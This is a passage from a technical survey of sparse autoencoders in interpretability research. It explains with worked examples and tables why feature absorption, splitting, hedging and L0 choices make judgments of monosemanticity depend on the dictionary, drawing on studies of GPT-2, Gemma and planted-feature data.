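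The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly argues that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together. It concludes that one shouldn't regard a sparse autoencoder as revealing a unique feature basis. In the example above, the further assumption is that "starts with S" is one feature, which comes from a person's knowledge of spelling. An experimenter could support this assumption by showing that later layers process the $f_1$ part of "short" as they process "sand".

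### Which latents can coexist

The absorption proof compares dictionaries along a single path. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) asked what must be true of any dictionary that no small change can improve. He replaced the encoder with whichever non-negative activations minimise the loss for each input, which makes the problem easier to analyse and removes effects specific to particular autoencoder designs.

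His main condition relates the angle between two latents' directions to when the latents are active. For latents A and B, it measures B's activation on a scale where −1 means off, 0 means its average over all inputs, and 1 means twice that average. The negative of the cosine of the angle between the two directions must lie between the lowest and highest values that B takes on this scale when A is off. The same must hold with A and B swapped.

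With more latents, each input on which A is off gives a point whose coordinates are the rescaled activations of all the latents. The convex hull of these points is the set of all their weighted averages. The point whose coordinates are A's cosines with all the latents, again with their signs reversed, must lie inside this hull.

If A is a latent for dogs and B a latent for labradors, B is off whenever A is off, so its only value on those inputs is −1. The cosine would then have to be 1, so the two latents would need the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a latent that fires on all dogs and a separate one for labradors, whatever the angle between the two features in the network.

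The same saving as before explains this. The labrador latent can include a little of the dog direction, and the dog latent can fire a little less on labradors to compensate. The dog latent is always active on labradors, so this never requires a negative activation. If some labradors occurred without the dog feature, the dog latent would need a negative activation on them to cancel the excess, but activations can't be negative.

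Two correlated latents can satisfy the condition even if they are active together most of the time, as long as the data include inputs on which each is off while the other ranges widely. Dorrell also shows that latents that are never active together satisfy the condition at any angle if each is off on at least half the inputs.

A sparse dictionary can therefore represent dogs and labradors in two ways. It can drop the general dog latent and have one latent for each breed, which is feature splitting. Or it can keep a labrador latent and restrict the dog latent to dogs that aren't labradors, which is absorption. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". In both cases the latents are mutually exclusive.

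The absorbed version of the S example passes his test. The S latent is on for 30 per cent of inputs and the "short" latent for 10 per cent, and they are never on together. The rescaled "short" latent ranges from −1 to 9 while the S latent is off, and the rescaled S latent ranges from −1 to about 2.3 while the "short" latent is off. The cosine between their directions is 0.71, and its negative, −0.71, lies in both ranges. The unabsorbed version fails because its directions are perpendicular, so passing would require 0 to equal −1.

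Dorrell applies the result to the base64 latent of Bricken and colleagues, which split into narrower latents in a larger dictionary, with no general latent left beside them. The loss would have removed a general latent that coexisted with narrower ones even if the network had a general representation of base64, so the missing latent is only weak evidence that the network lacks one.

A similar condition covers features that the dictionary leaves out. If a dictionary has a dog latent but none for Labradors, the optimal dog direction must include some of the Labrador direction, even if the two are perpendicular in the network. The dog latent might therefore seem correct judging by the inputs that activate it, while its direction includes part of a feature missing from the dictionary. The dictionary can also omit a feature that varies widely whether or not each latent is on.

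### A check on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on an existing sparse autoencoder for the eighth block of GPT-2 small. On the kind of web text used for training, he checked about 14 million pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents and found no violations. He also found none in sampled sets of up to 100 latents.

The pairwise test is a weak check for nesting. Two latents whose directions are at most 90 degrees apart pass if there is even one input on which the narrower latent reaches its average activation while the broader one is off. This average is usually low because it includes all the inputs on which the latent is inactive. The result therefore rules out strictly nested pairs in the sample but not nearly nested ones. It also confirms the prediction that a well-optimised dictionary should pass on its training data whether or not the network's own features are exclusive.

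Some other data did produce violations, so the test can fail. There were none on English Wikipedia but some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Violations also became more common when Dorrell applied the autoencoder to layers further from the one it was trained on.

In many of the violating pairs, one latent fired every time the other did. A latent that responds to French loan words in English text fired widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a latent for words like "as" fired. On code, a latent for stray spaces fired on indentation generally, while a latent that responds to islands and beaches on web text fired only on nested indentation.

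Whether latents are exclusive therefore depends on the distribution of inputs, and so do judgments based on exclusivity. For example, someone who judged the loan-word latent from English text would describe it too narrowly for French.

Dorrell notes that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them and still be far from optimal. He adds that they concern the idealised problem without an encoder, and that he tested them only on pairs and on samples of latents. He also leaves open whether networks represent information as sparse sums of directions.

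### Wider dictionaries and combinations

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, gave an earlier argument that explains why splitting continues as dictionaries grow, which Dorrell's argument about nesting doesn't explain by itself. Till considered three features, two common and one rare, and a dictionary with three latents. The obvious solution is one latent per feature, but the dictionary could instead have one latent for each common feature occurring alone and one for the two occurring together, leaving none for the rare feature.

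Which latent is better depends on $\lambda$ and on how often the features occur. Suppose the feature directions are perpendicular unit vectors and each input gets the best possible activations. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the latent for the combination gives a lower loss if the two common features occur together more than about 7.6 times as often as the rare feature. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the threshold is about 84 times. A smaller penalty therefore favours the latent for the rare feature, but Till points out that it also weakens the pressure towards sparse latents, and he doubts that a good compromise always exists.

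Adding a fourth latent solves the problem if the common features always occur in the same proportions. If the proportions vary, the extra latent may represent another mixture of the same two features. A wide dictionary can therefore fill up with combinations of features.

Till applied this to latents that Bricken and colleagues had found for the word "the" in mathematical prose and in physics writing. Bricken and colleagues suggested that larger dictionaries might be approaching a set of very fine features in the network. On Till's account, the network could have only three features, one for "the" and one for each kind of prose, and the autoencoder learns a separate latent for "the" in each kind.

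He proposed testing this by adding a penalty on directions that aren't perpendicular. A commenter tried it on a dictionary of 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score dropped only from 0.846 to 0.828 at a similar L0. The small drop is compatible with Till's account, but it doesn't show that the new latents match the network's features.

Dorrell's analysis takes the argument to its limit. When two latents are active on an input, replacing them with a new latent that points along their combined vector lowers the total activation, just as walking diagonally across a field is shorter than following two of its sides. For example, two perpendicular contributions of 1 each add up to 2, but a single latent can represent both with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. If there is no penalty for adding latents, making this replacement for every such input minimizes the total activation.

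In the limit, each *ray* of data gets its own latent. A ray is a half-line that starts at the decoder's constant vector $b_d$, so inputs on the same ray differ only in their distance from $b_d$. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the best $b_d$ is the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. When $\lambda$ is larger, inputs close to $b_d$ can go without a latent.

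Features stop splitting when the data contain no new rays. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, and only four latents became active, one for each arm. Data that lie along a single line need at most two latents, which point in opposite directions. This result matches the opposed pairs of frequently active latents that other researchers found in Gemma 2. A judge who looked at each latent in such a pair separately could mistake one feature with high and low values for two features.

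Real activation vectors rarely share a ray exactly, so the limit allows nearly as many latents as there are inputs. Dictionaries in use have far fewer latents than training vectors, so they are far from this limit. But the result shows that nothing in the loss would make a large enough dictionary stop splitting once it had found the network's own features.

A still simpler example shows that a lower loss can come with a worse feature set. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses artificial activations in 100 dimensions. Each activation is either $\mu$ or $-\mu$, with equal probability, plus random noise of variance 1 in every dimension. The obvious feature set has two features, one for each sign. An autoencoder with two latents approximately learns both when $\lambda$ is between 1 and 3.

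Now keep those two latents and add 998 random directions at right angles to $\mu$, for 1,000 latents in all. If the noise on an input has size $c$ along one of these directions and its latent has activation $z$, the loss changes by

$$-2cz + z^2 + \lambda z$$

This is negative for a small enough positive $z$ whenever $c$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, each random direction meets this condition on about 16 per cent of inputs. The directions overlap slightly, so turning on every latent that meets it would overshoot, but an ordinary encoder can avoid this with a high threshold. If each random latent has activation $c - 3$ when $c$ is above 3 and zero otherwise, one or two are active on a typical input, and the average loss falls by about 1.7.

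That gain is small compared with the noise, which accounts for a squared error of about 100. But the larger dictionary still has the lower loss, and 998 of its latents respond only to chance patterns. Each of these fires on about one input in 740, so it would look very specific if judged by sparsity alone.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some features seem to need more than one direction. The months of the year, for example, form a ring in the activations of the language model Mistral-7B, and moving an activation around the ring changes the probabilities the model gives to month names. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved that an ordinary dictionary can split such a feature into many latents.

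Their first result concerns how many directions a feature needs. Suppose a feature fills part of a space of $d$ dimensions, at distance $t$ from the origin, and the autoencoder may use at most $k$ latents for it at a time. If $k$ is less than $d$, the number of directions needed to keep every reconstruction error below $\varepsilon$ is at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a full circle of radius 1 and one active latent, a direct calculation gives 16 directions for an error of at most 0.1 and 158 for an error of at most 0.01. (These figures allow negative activations. Ordinary latents, which can't be negative, need about twice as many.) Once $k$ reaches $d$, a fixed set of $d$ directions is enough.

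The bound assumes that the feature varies continuously over at least a small patch. If the twelve months were twelve separate points, a dictionary would need at most twelve directions to represent them, however small the allowed error. The bound also assumes a tight limit on how many latents can be active for the feature. An autoencoder with dozens of active latents could use two for the months, unless it needs them all to represent the rest of the text.

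Their second result removes the budget but keeps the sparsity penalty. Even if the dictionary already contains a perfect set of $d$ perpendicular directions for the feature, adding almost any other direction in the same space lowers the expected loss. The reason is again that a point halfway between two directions incurs a smaller sparsity penalty when it has its own latent. The proof assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere, a moderate $\lambda$ and the best possible activations. Dalili and Mahdavi note that the result doesn't apply to TopK autoencoders.

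They also propose a subspace-aware autoencoder, which replaces single directions with groups of directions and limits how many groups are active, without penalizing the individual activations inside a group. For one feature in isolation, they prove that the best solution under their loss uses a single group that spans the feature's whole space. They don't prove this for several features at once.

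An experiment on GPT-2 small compared 4,096 groups of six directions with ordinary dictionaries that had the same total number of directions. The task was to predict which member of a family, such as weekdays, was present, using either one group or up to six ordinary latents that detected the family. Accuracy was 86.2 per cent with the groups and 68.9 per cent with the best ordinary dictionary. The groups also showed less absorption. But they reconstructed activations slightly less well, and short written explanations predicted when they would fire less accurately, at 83.2 per cent against 86.3 to 88.4 per cent for the ordinary dictionaries.

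The lower score for explanations illustrates how judgments of monosemanticity depend on the unit being judged. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, with each kind in its own region of the group's six-dimensional space. The group would be monosemantic if all expressions of time counted as one concept, but polysemantic if the four kinds counted as separate, unrelated concepts. An ordinary dictionary might divide the same activations among latents that each look simpler.

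### When a shared latent is cheaper

In all these cases, making latents more specific lowers the sparsity penalty, but the penalty can also favor more general latents. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers families such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as members. Each member's direction is the sum of a shared family direction of length 1 and an individual part of length $\alpha$. The individual parts are perpendicular to one another and to the shared direction. When $k$ members are present, the activation is the sum of their directions.

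Suppose the loss charges $\lambda$ for every active latent, whatever its activation. A dictionary with a separate latent for each member rebuilds the activation exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with one latent for the whole family costs only $\lambda$, but it misses the individual parts, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is at least as cheap when $\lambda + \alpha^2 k \le \lambda k$, which means

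$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this boundary is 0.5 when two members are present and about 0.31 when five are. If only one member is ever present, there is no boundary, because both dictionaries use a single latent and only the dictionary with separate latents is exact. Strong sparsity pressure can therefore make a dictionary coarser when related features occur together, even though it encourages narrow, exclusive latents when those features occur one at a time.

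The theorem compares only these two pure strategies. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial data, and in 12 of 16 settings the dictionaries switched between them close to the predicted point. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a shared latent alongside individual ones.

They also measured how much more closely the directions in published dictionaries for Pythia-160m, a small language model, matched each family as a whole than its individual members. The results followed the predicted order across held-out families, with correlations of magnitude 0.61 at layer 6 and 0.91 at layer 11. They chose this measure after finding that their preregistered one depended heavily on family size, but they fixed it before scoring the held-out families. The correlations support the predicted ordering, but they don't show that real dictionaries switch at the calculated value of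 $\lambda$.

*HiPACE* calls the shared solution "absorption" because the parent latent replaces its children, so a dictionary with a lot of absorption has a fruit latent and no apple latent. Chanin and colleagues use the word for the reverse, where the dictionary has an apple latent and a fruit latent that does not activate on apples. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the difference and distinguish three notions of absorption in the literature, so absorption figures from different papers may not measure the same thing.

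### Monosemantic by construction

The S example shows what absorption does to a verdict. Take the feature set "starts with S" and "is the word *short*", and say that a latent responds to a feature if its mean activation on inputs with that feature is at least 0.5. With the earlier proportions and directions of length 1, the mean activations are:

| Latent | Feature | No absorption | Full absorption |
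|---|---|---|---|
| S latent | "starts with S" | 1 | 0.75 |
| S latent | "is the word *short*" | 1 | 0 |
| "short" latent | "starts with S" | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| "short" latent | "is the word *short*" | 1 | 1.41 |

Without absorption, the S latent responds to both features, so it is polysemantic if the judge counts a spelling pattern and a particular word as unrelated. With full absorption, each latent responds to exactly one feature, so both are monosemantic. Yet under the proof's assumptions, only the dictionary without absorption matches the network's two directions. A judge who counts the two features as related would call every latent in both dictionaries monosemantic and so wouldn't notice the difference.

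After absorption, the "short" latent fires on only one word, but its direction is an equal mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$. Turning the latent up would therefore push the activations towards both features.

A latent can therefore look monosemantic because the loss made it exclusive, in which case its clean list of triggers is weak evidence that the network treats those inputs as a separate category. A broad latent that stays active across many changes of context is harder to explain this way, since a wide dictionary could often lower its loss by splitting it. But it may also have remained unsplit only because the dictionary had too few latents.

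## Experiments on data with planted features

When the dictionary an autoencoder learns from a real network disagrees with a person's list of features, either could be wrong. Some experimenters remove this doubt by training the autoencoder on artificial activations built from features they planted, so the correct answer is known. They choose a direction for each feature, decide how often it occurs and with which others, and create each activation by adding up the directions of the features present.

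### Too few latents

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, started with two features along perpendicular directions and an autoencoder with a single latent. At best, that latent can represent one feature and ignore the other. It did so when the features occurred independently, on 25 and 20 per cent of inputs. The latent learned the more common feature, and the decoder's constant vector included 0.2 of the other, which is its average value.

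Correlated features instead produced feature hedging. When the second feature occurred only with the first, on a fifth of the inputs containing the first, the latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. When the second feature was more likely to occur on inputs without the first than on inputs with it, the direction contained a negative amount of the second feature.

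The reconstruction error causes this, as the earlier S example shows. There, 30 per cent of inputs are S-words other than "short", with activation vector $f_1$, and 10 per cent are the word "short", with vector $f_1 + f_2$. Chanin and colleagues used the same proportions when they plotted the loss of a one-latent autoencoder. Suppose the latent's direction lies at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$, and its activation is the length of the input along that direction. The average squared error is then

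$$0.3 \sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A latent that points exactly along $f_1$ has an error of 0.1, all of it from "short". Tilting the latent towards $f_2$ slightly worsens the reconstruction of other S-words but improves the reconstruction of "short" by more. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when the latent is tilted by about 17 degrees, the angle that satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2 \times 0.1 / 0.3$. If "short" made up 30 per cent of inputs and other S-words 10 per cent, the best angle would be about 40 degrees, close to an equal blend of $f_1$ and $f_2$.

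A sparsity penalty doesn't help when one feature is nested inside the other, because the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as the correct one. In this example, setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 moves the best angle by less than a fifth of a degree. The penalty can help when two features are correlated but each also occurs alone, since a blended latent then fires on extra inputs. In that case the blend appeared at a penalty of 0.001 and disappeared at 0.1. An autoencoder with two latents recovered both features without blending them, even at 0.001.

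To look for hedging in a real network, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and continued training. If an old latent had blended in part of a feature that now had its own latent, its direction should lose that part. The old directions changed in this way by more than random directions would explain at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the change was much larger at 4,096 latents and below. In a separate test with a single added latent, the new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose direction lost the most of this feature responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

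### The same data judged at two widths

For nested features, adding a latent replaces one mismatch with another. With one latent the S data produce hedging, and with two they favour absorption. The table sets the best one-latent dictionary beside the fully absorbed one from earlier, with each latent's mean activation on inputs that have each planted feature:

| Dictionary | Latent | "starts with S" | "is the word *short*" |
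|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | blended latent | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Two latents | S latent | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two latents | "short" latent | 0.35 | 1.41 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the single latent responds to both features, so it is polysemantic if a judge counts them as unrelated. Both latents in the wider dictionary are still monosemantic, but the S latent responds only to S-words other than "short", a category that is narrower than the planted feature and isn't on the list.

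The activations don't show the hedging. A latent exactly along $f_1$ would have a mean of 1 on both features, so it would also count as polysemantic. The two latents differ in direction, so turning up the blended one adds some of the "short" feature to every input, while turning up the correct one doesn't.

Chanin and colleagues saw both effects in one set of artificial data, which had a parent feature and three child features that occurred only with it. They used a Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains small dictionaries nested inside a large one. When the parent's latent alone had to reconstruct the input, its encoder weights included positive amounts of the child features. In an ordinary dictionary of four latents, its encoder weights included negative amounts of them, which switch the latent off when a child is present.

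### Too few or too many active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still blend features if too few latents may be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* tested this with five perpendicular features, an average of two present per input, and correlated one feature with each of the other four. An autoencoder with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Another autoencoder started at the correct dictionary, but training it with an L0 of 1.8 mixed some of the correlated feature into each of the other four latents. These latents took on negative amounts of that feature when the correlations were negative, and none when there was no correlation.

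The arithmetic is similar to that of hedging. If an input has two features and only one latent may fire, a latent that includes some of both misses less of the input than a latent for one feature alone, which misses the other feature completely.

A larger test used 50 features, with 11 present on average. The autoencoder recovered the features at an L0 of 11, but at an L0 of 5 every latent was a blend of features. The blended dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. Researchers often compare autoencoder designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, but when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary would look worse than a wrong one on such a plot.

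At an L0 of 18, some latents were also blends, though many were still correct. A high L0 limit lets the autoencoder use more latents than it needs. For example, take two perpendicular features and a dictionary with the directions $0.98 f_1 - 0.2 f_2$ and $0.98 f_2 - 0.2 f_1$. Activations of about 1.06 and 0.22 rebuild $f_1$ exactly. This takes two latents instead of one, but without a sparsity penalty, training does not discourage the extra latent as long as the total stays within the limit.

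The right L0 also depends on the width. With 25 latents for the same 50 features, the latents were cleanest when L0 was near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at a time. Even then, they contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own.

The results also depended on how L0 changed during training. Autoencoders that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 recovered the features, while those that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many latents that blended features. Two dictionaries with the same final width and L0 can therefore give someone judging polysemanticity different sets of features.

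In the artificial data, the directions in a dictionary overlapped least when L0 was correct, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes using overlap to detect a badly chosen L0 in real networks. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Single latents and small groups of latents also predicted labelled concepts best near that point. Many published dictionaries have an L0 below 100, which suggests that blending is common in them. Overlap is better for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one, because it sometimes stays nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values.

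### Thousands of planted features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space, with about 34 present in an average input. They arranged 10,880 of the features in trees, much as "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal", so that a child could occur only with its parent and never with its siblings. They also added weaker correlations across the whole set of features and made some features hundreds of times as common as others.

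They trained five autoencoder designs, each with 4,096 latents, and matched every latent to the planted feature closest to its direction. They scored each latent as a detector of its matched feature. *Precision* is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and *recall* is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines the two, with 1 as a perfect score.

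The best design, a Matryoshka autoencoder, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the missing information was available in the activations. Nor does the number of latents by itself rule out a perfect score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a control dictionary for the same data with one latent for each of those 4,096 features, which scores 1 by construction. (Its activations come from the answer key, so it doesn't show that an ordinary encoder could do as well.)

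Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision. At a high L0, a latent fires on more inputs that lack its feature, so a judge is more likely to call it polysemantic. At a low L0, it misses more of the feature's occurrences and can seem to detect a narrower feature. The planted features are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the autoencoder's L0 setting.

The matching pursuit autoencoder had the best reconstruction of the designs tested but recovered the planted features poorly. It picks latents one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what remains to be reconstructed. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, the autoencoder reconstructed the data better but recovered them less accurately. They conclude that it exploits accidental overlaps between features.

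They also conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders rather than the linear representation hypothesis, which holds by construction in their data. Their results do show that autoencoders can fail even when the hypothesis is true, but a real network could also depart from the hypothesis and cause further failures.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, isolated the effect of the autoencoder's design. They planted 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average, and gave every autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. Any failure therefore could not have been caused by too few latents, a wrong L0 or correlated features.

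When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each input, found a close match (a cosine above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. Two other designs also recovered almost none. Yet these three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations, which researchers would usually consider fairly good reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on active latents for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

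When some features were made much rarer than others, TopK's recovery fell to 43 per cent, while the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance and mostly found the common features. A judge using such a dictionary would have no latents for most of the rare features.

### Near-perfect reconstruction without recovery

Reconstruction and recovery diverged even more in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, by Alexis Plascencia. He planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and paired them. In a chosen fraction of the pairs, one feature could occur only with the other. He then trained ordinary autoencoders, with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, under ten combinations of nesting, penalty and width. He trained each combination from 20 random starting points, for 200 runs in all.

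Full recovery required every planted feature to have its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the two. A merge required a latent almost exactly equal to a mixture of two features and clearly different from either alone. Neither happened in any run. The average reconstruction error was at most about a thousandth of the typical squared length of an activation vector, but the median feature had a cosine of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent.

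A merge is defined as a mixture of exactly two features, so the absence of merges doesn't rule out latents that blend five or ten. Most latents in these runs were probably blends of that sort, which would make them polysemantic relative to the planted features. But across 44 runs, 215 features had a matching latent, out of 51,200 possible matches, so Plascencia's conclusion that every latent is far from every planted feature is too strong.

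The low error is less surprising given how many latents were active. With no nesting and the strongest penalty, nearly half of the 256 latents were active, counting even tiny activations, for an average input with only 8 planted features. In every combination, the average number of active latents exceeded 64, the dimension of the space. A dictionary that can combine so many directions can reconstruct almost any vector without finding the features. These runs resemble the autoencoders with too high an L0 in *Sparse but Wrong*, despite the penalty meant to keep L0 low.

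Plascencia tested two simpler explanations on one combination. Doubling the length of training and switching to a more common training method, which uses small random batches, each changed almost nothing. He then used the small-batch method, which was faster, for 3,300 further runs covering all 165 combinations in the original plan. Again, no run produced a full recovery or a merge, though a third of them had only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 features. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 helped most, but only raised the share of matched features from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

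The amount of nesting made little difference. This is compatible with the two-feature derivations of absorption, which concern the best possible dictionary, because these autoencoders had many more features to represent and had to compute activations with a simple encoder. Nesting also made the child features rarer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of nesting from the effect of rarity.

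### The network's own features

In all these studies, the experimenter wrote the list of features that counts as the correct answer. That is fair for artificial data, because the experimenter used the list to generate the data. A trained network has no such list, and Shi and colleagues note that researchers can only estimate its features indirectly.

A network may also merge correlated features itself. Suppose it had only one direction to represent both "starts with S" and "is the word *short*", and had to reconstruct both as accurately as possible with a linear readout. It would be minimizing the same error as the one-latent autoencoder, so its best direction would be the same 17-degree blend. An autoencoder trained on this network could learn one latent along that direction. That latent would describe the network correctly, even though it would look hedged when compared with the two-item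 list.

Adding latents, as Chanin and colleagues did with Gemma, doesn't fully distinguish hedging from feature splitting. If a latent loses part of its direction to a new one, it may have been hedging, or the wider dictionary may have split a single feature, since a feature's activations in a real network rarely all point in exactly the same direction.

The recovery rates are also hard to generalize to real networks. Changing only how often features occurred cut TopK's recovery from 99.9 to 43 per cent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge they don't know how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deeply they nest. Their data also leave out complex geometry among the features, and they warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

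Even in artificial data, the planted list of features may not be the only one that fits. The alternative list for the S data, "S-word other than *short*" and "*short*", works because every feature there has a strength of exactly 1 when present. If the strengths of $f_1$ and $f_2$ vary independently, the vectors for "short" spread over the plane between those two directions instead of falling on a single ray. The two planted directions can still rebuild these vectors exactly, but the alternative list's single direction for "short" cannot.

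## Dictionaries of different sizes and seeds trained on one model

Experimenters can also train several autoencoders on the same layer of one trained language model and compare their latents. Because the model stays the same, any differences between the latents come from the autoencoders.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same layer of 512 neurons. One dictionary had a single latent for base64 text. A larger one had three latents instead, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

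The first dictionary therefore gives the coarse feature list from the earlier base64 example, and the larger one gives the fine list.

A larger dictionary can also have latents for things that a smaller one misses altogether. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Adly Templeton that a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one didn't represent.

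### Two readings of splitting

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might find the network's true features. On this view, the network has separate features for base64 letters, digits and encoded text, and stores them along similar directions. A small dictionary has too few latents to separate them, so it approximates all three with one latent.

Till defended the rival reading, that the network has fewer features and the fine latents are composites of them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, although they contain no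 information that the six lack.

The two dictionaries produce opposite verdicts. Suppose all nine combinations are equally common, the colours and shapes lie along perpendicular directions of length 1, and a latent responds to a feature if its mean activation on that feature is at least 0.4. The mean activations include:

| Latent | "blue" | "square" | "blue square" | "blue circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
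| "blue" latent, small dictionary | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| "blue square" latent, large dictionary | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0 |

On the list of six features, the "blue" latent responds to one feature, "blue", while the "blue square" latent responds to two, a colour and a shape. On the list of nine, the "blue" latent responds to three features and the "blue square" latent to one. A judge could still call the "blue" latent monosemantic by counting all blue shapes as related, but counting "blue" and "square" as related is harder to justify.

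Latents that split from the same broader latent often have similar directions, as both readings predict. Their directions could be close because the fine latents match true features that are similar, or because they are composites that share a part. For instance, the composite directions for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain "blue".

The first reading also requires splitting to stop at some point. The loss can provably keep favouring new latents for ever finer divisions of the data, so it is risky to assume that the finest latents trained so far are the true features.

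### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary could provide *canonical units*. They required the set of units to be unique (it has no alternative versions), complete (it includes every feature) and atomic (none of its members divides into smaller parts).

To test completeness, they moved latents between dictionaries, a method they call stitching. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The procedure for a smaller and a larger dictionary is:

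1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find the highest cosine between its direction and any direction in the smaller one.
2. Call the latent *novel* if this cosine is below 0.7, and a *reconstruction latent* if it is above.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller dictionary one by one, and measure how the reconstruction error changes.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller dictionary with which it has a cosine above 0.7. Then swap each linked group, taking out the old latents and putting in the new ones.

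Reconstruction latents have to replace old latents because adding them to the dictionary would represent the same information twice. Its reconstruction would then overshoot, as it would if two copies of a "blue" latent both fired on every blue object.

One example of a novel latent is the "make sure" latent in the dictionary with 1,536 latents. The most similar latent in the smallest dictionary, which has 768 latents, responded to words like "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.35. When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than when it was inactive, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary. By contrast, both dictionaries had a latent for the word "with", and the cosine similarity between those two latents was 0.99.

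Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, report what happened when they added each of the 1,536 latents to the smallest dictionary separately:

| Type of latent | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

The threshold therefore predicted the direction of the change for about 80 per cent of the latents. Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the error by almost 10 per cent, so the smaller dictionary was clearly incomplete. The full dictionary of 1,536 latents has an error about 18 per cent lower than the smallest one, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the difference. The stitched dictionary also has more latents active at a time, which makes the comparison less exact.

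By contrast, most swaps of reconstruction latents slightly raised the error but lowered L0. This would be expected if the larger dictionary used these latents mainly to represent, more sparsely, information the smaller one already captured. Some were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which fits the composite reading better than a simple split of one latent into several.

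The cosine threshold can't reliably identify composites. A latent that combines two perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent. One that combines three such directions equally has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller dictionary already had all three directions. Such latents were probably rare here, since they should usually raise the error and only 29 novel latents did.

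Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for two published Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, because new latents stopped helping at that value. Shi and colleagues object that the cosines vary continuously, so any threshold imposes a sharp division that isn't in the data. A different threshold would change which latents count as novel, but adding latents like the one for "make sure" would still bring an improvement.

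A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post noted that a single dictionary can split some features too finely and still lack latents for rare ones. To try to combine the strengths of several sizes, Bussmann and Leask started with the smallest dictionary, added novel latents from each larger one, and retrained the directions. The resulting dictionary had 40,214 latents and reconstructed activations better than the one with 98,304. It also had a much higher L0, so it isn't clearly a better feature list, and it adds another set of features that a judge could choose.

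### Taking latents apart

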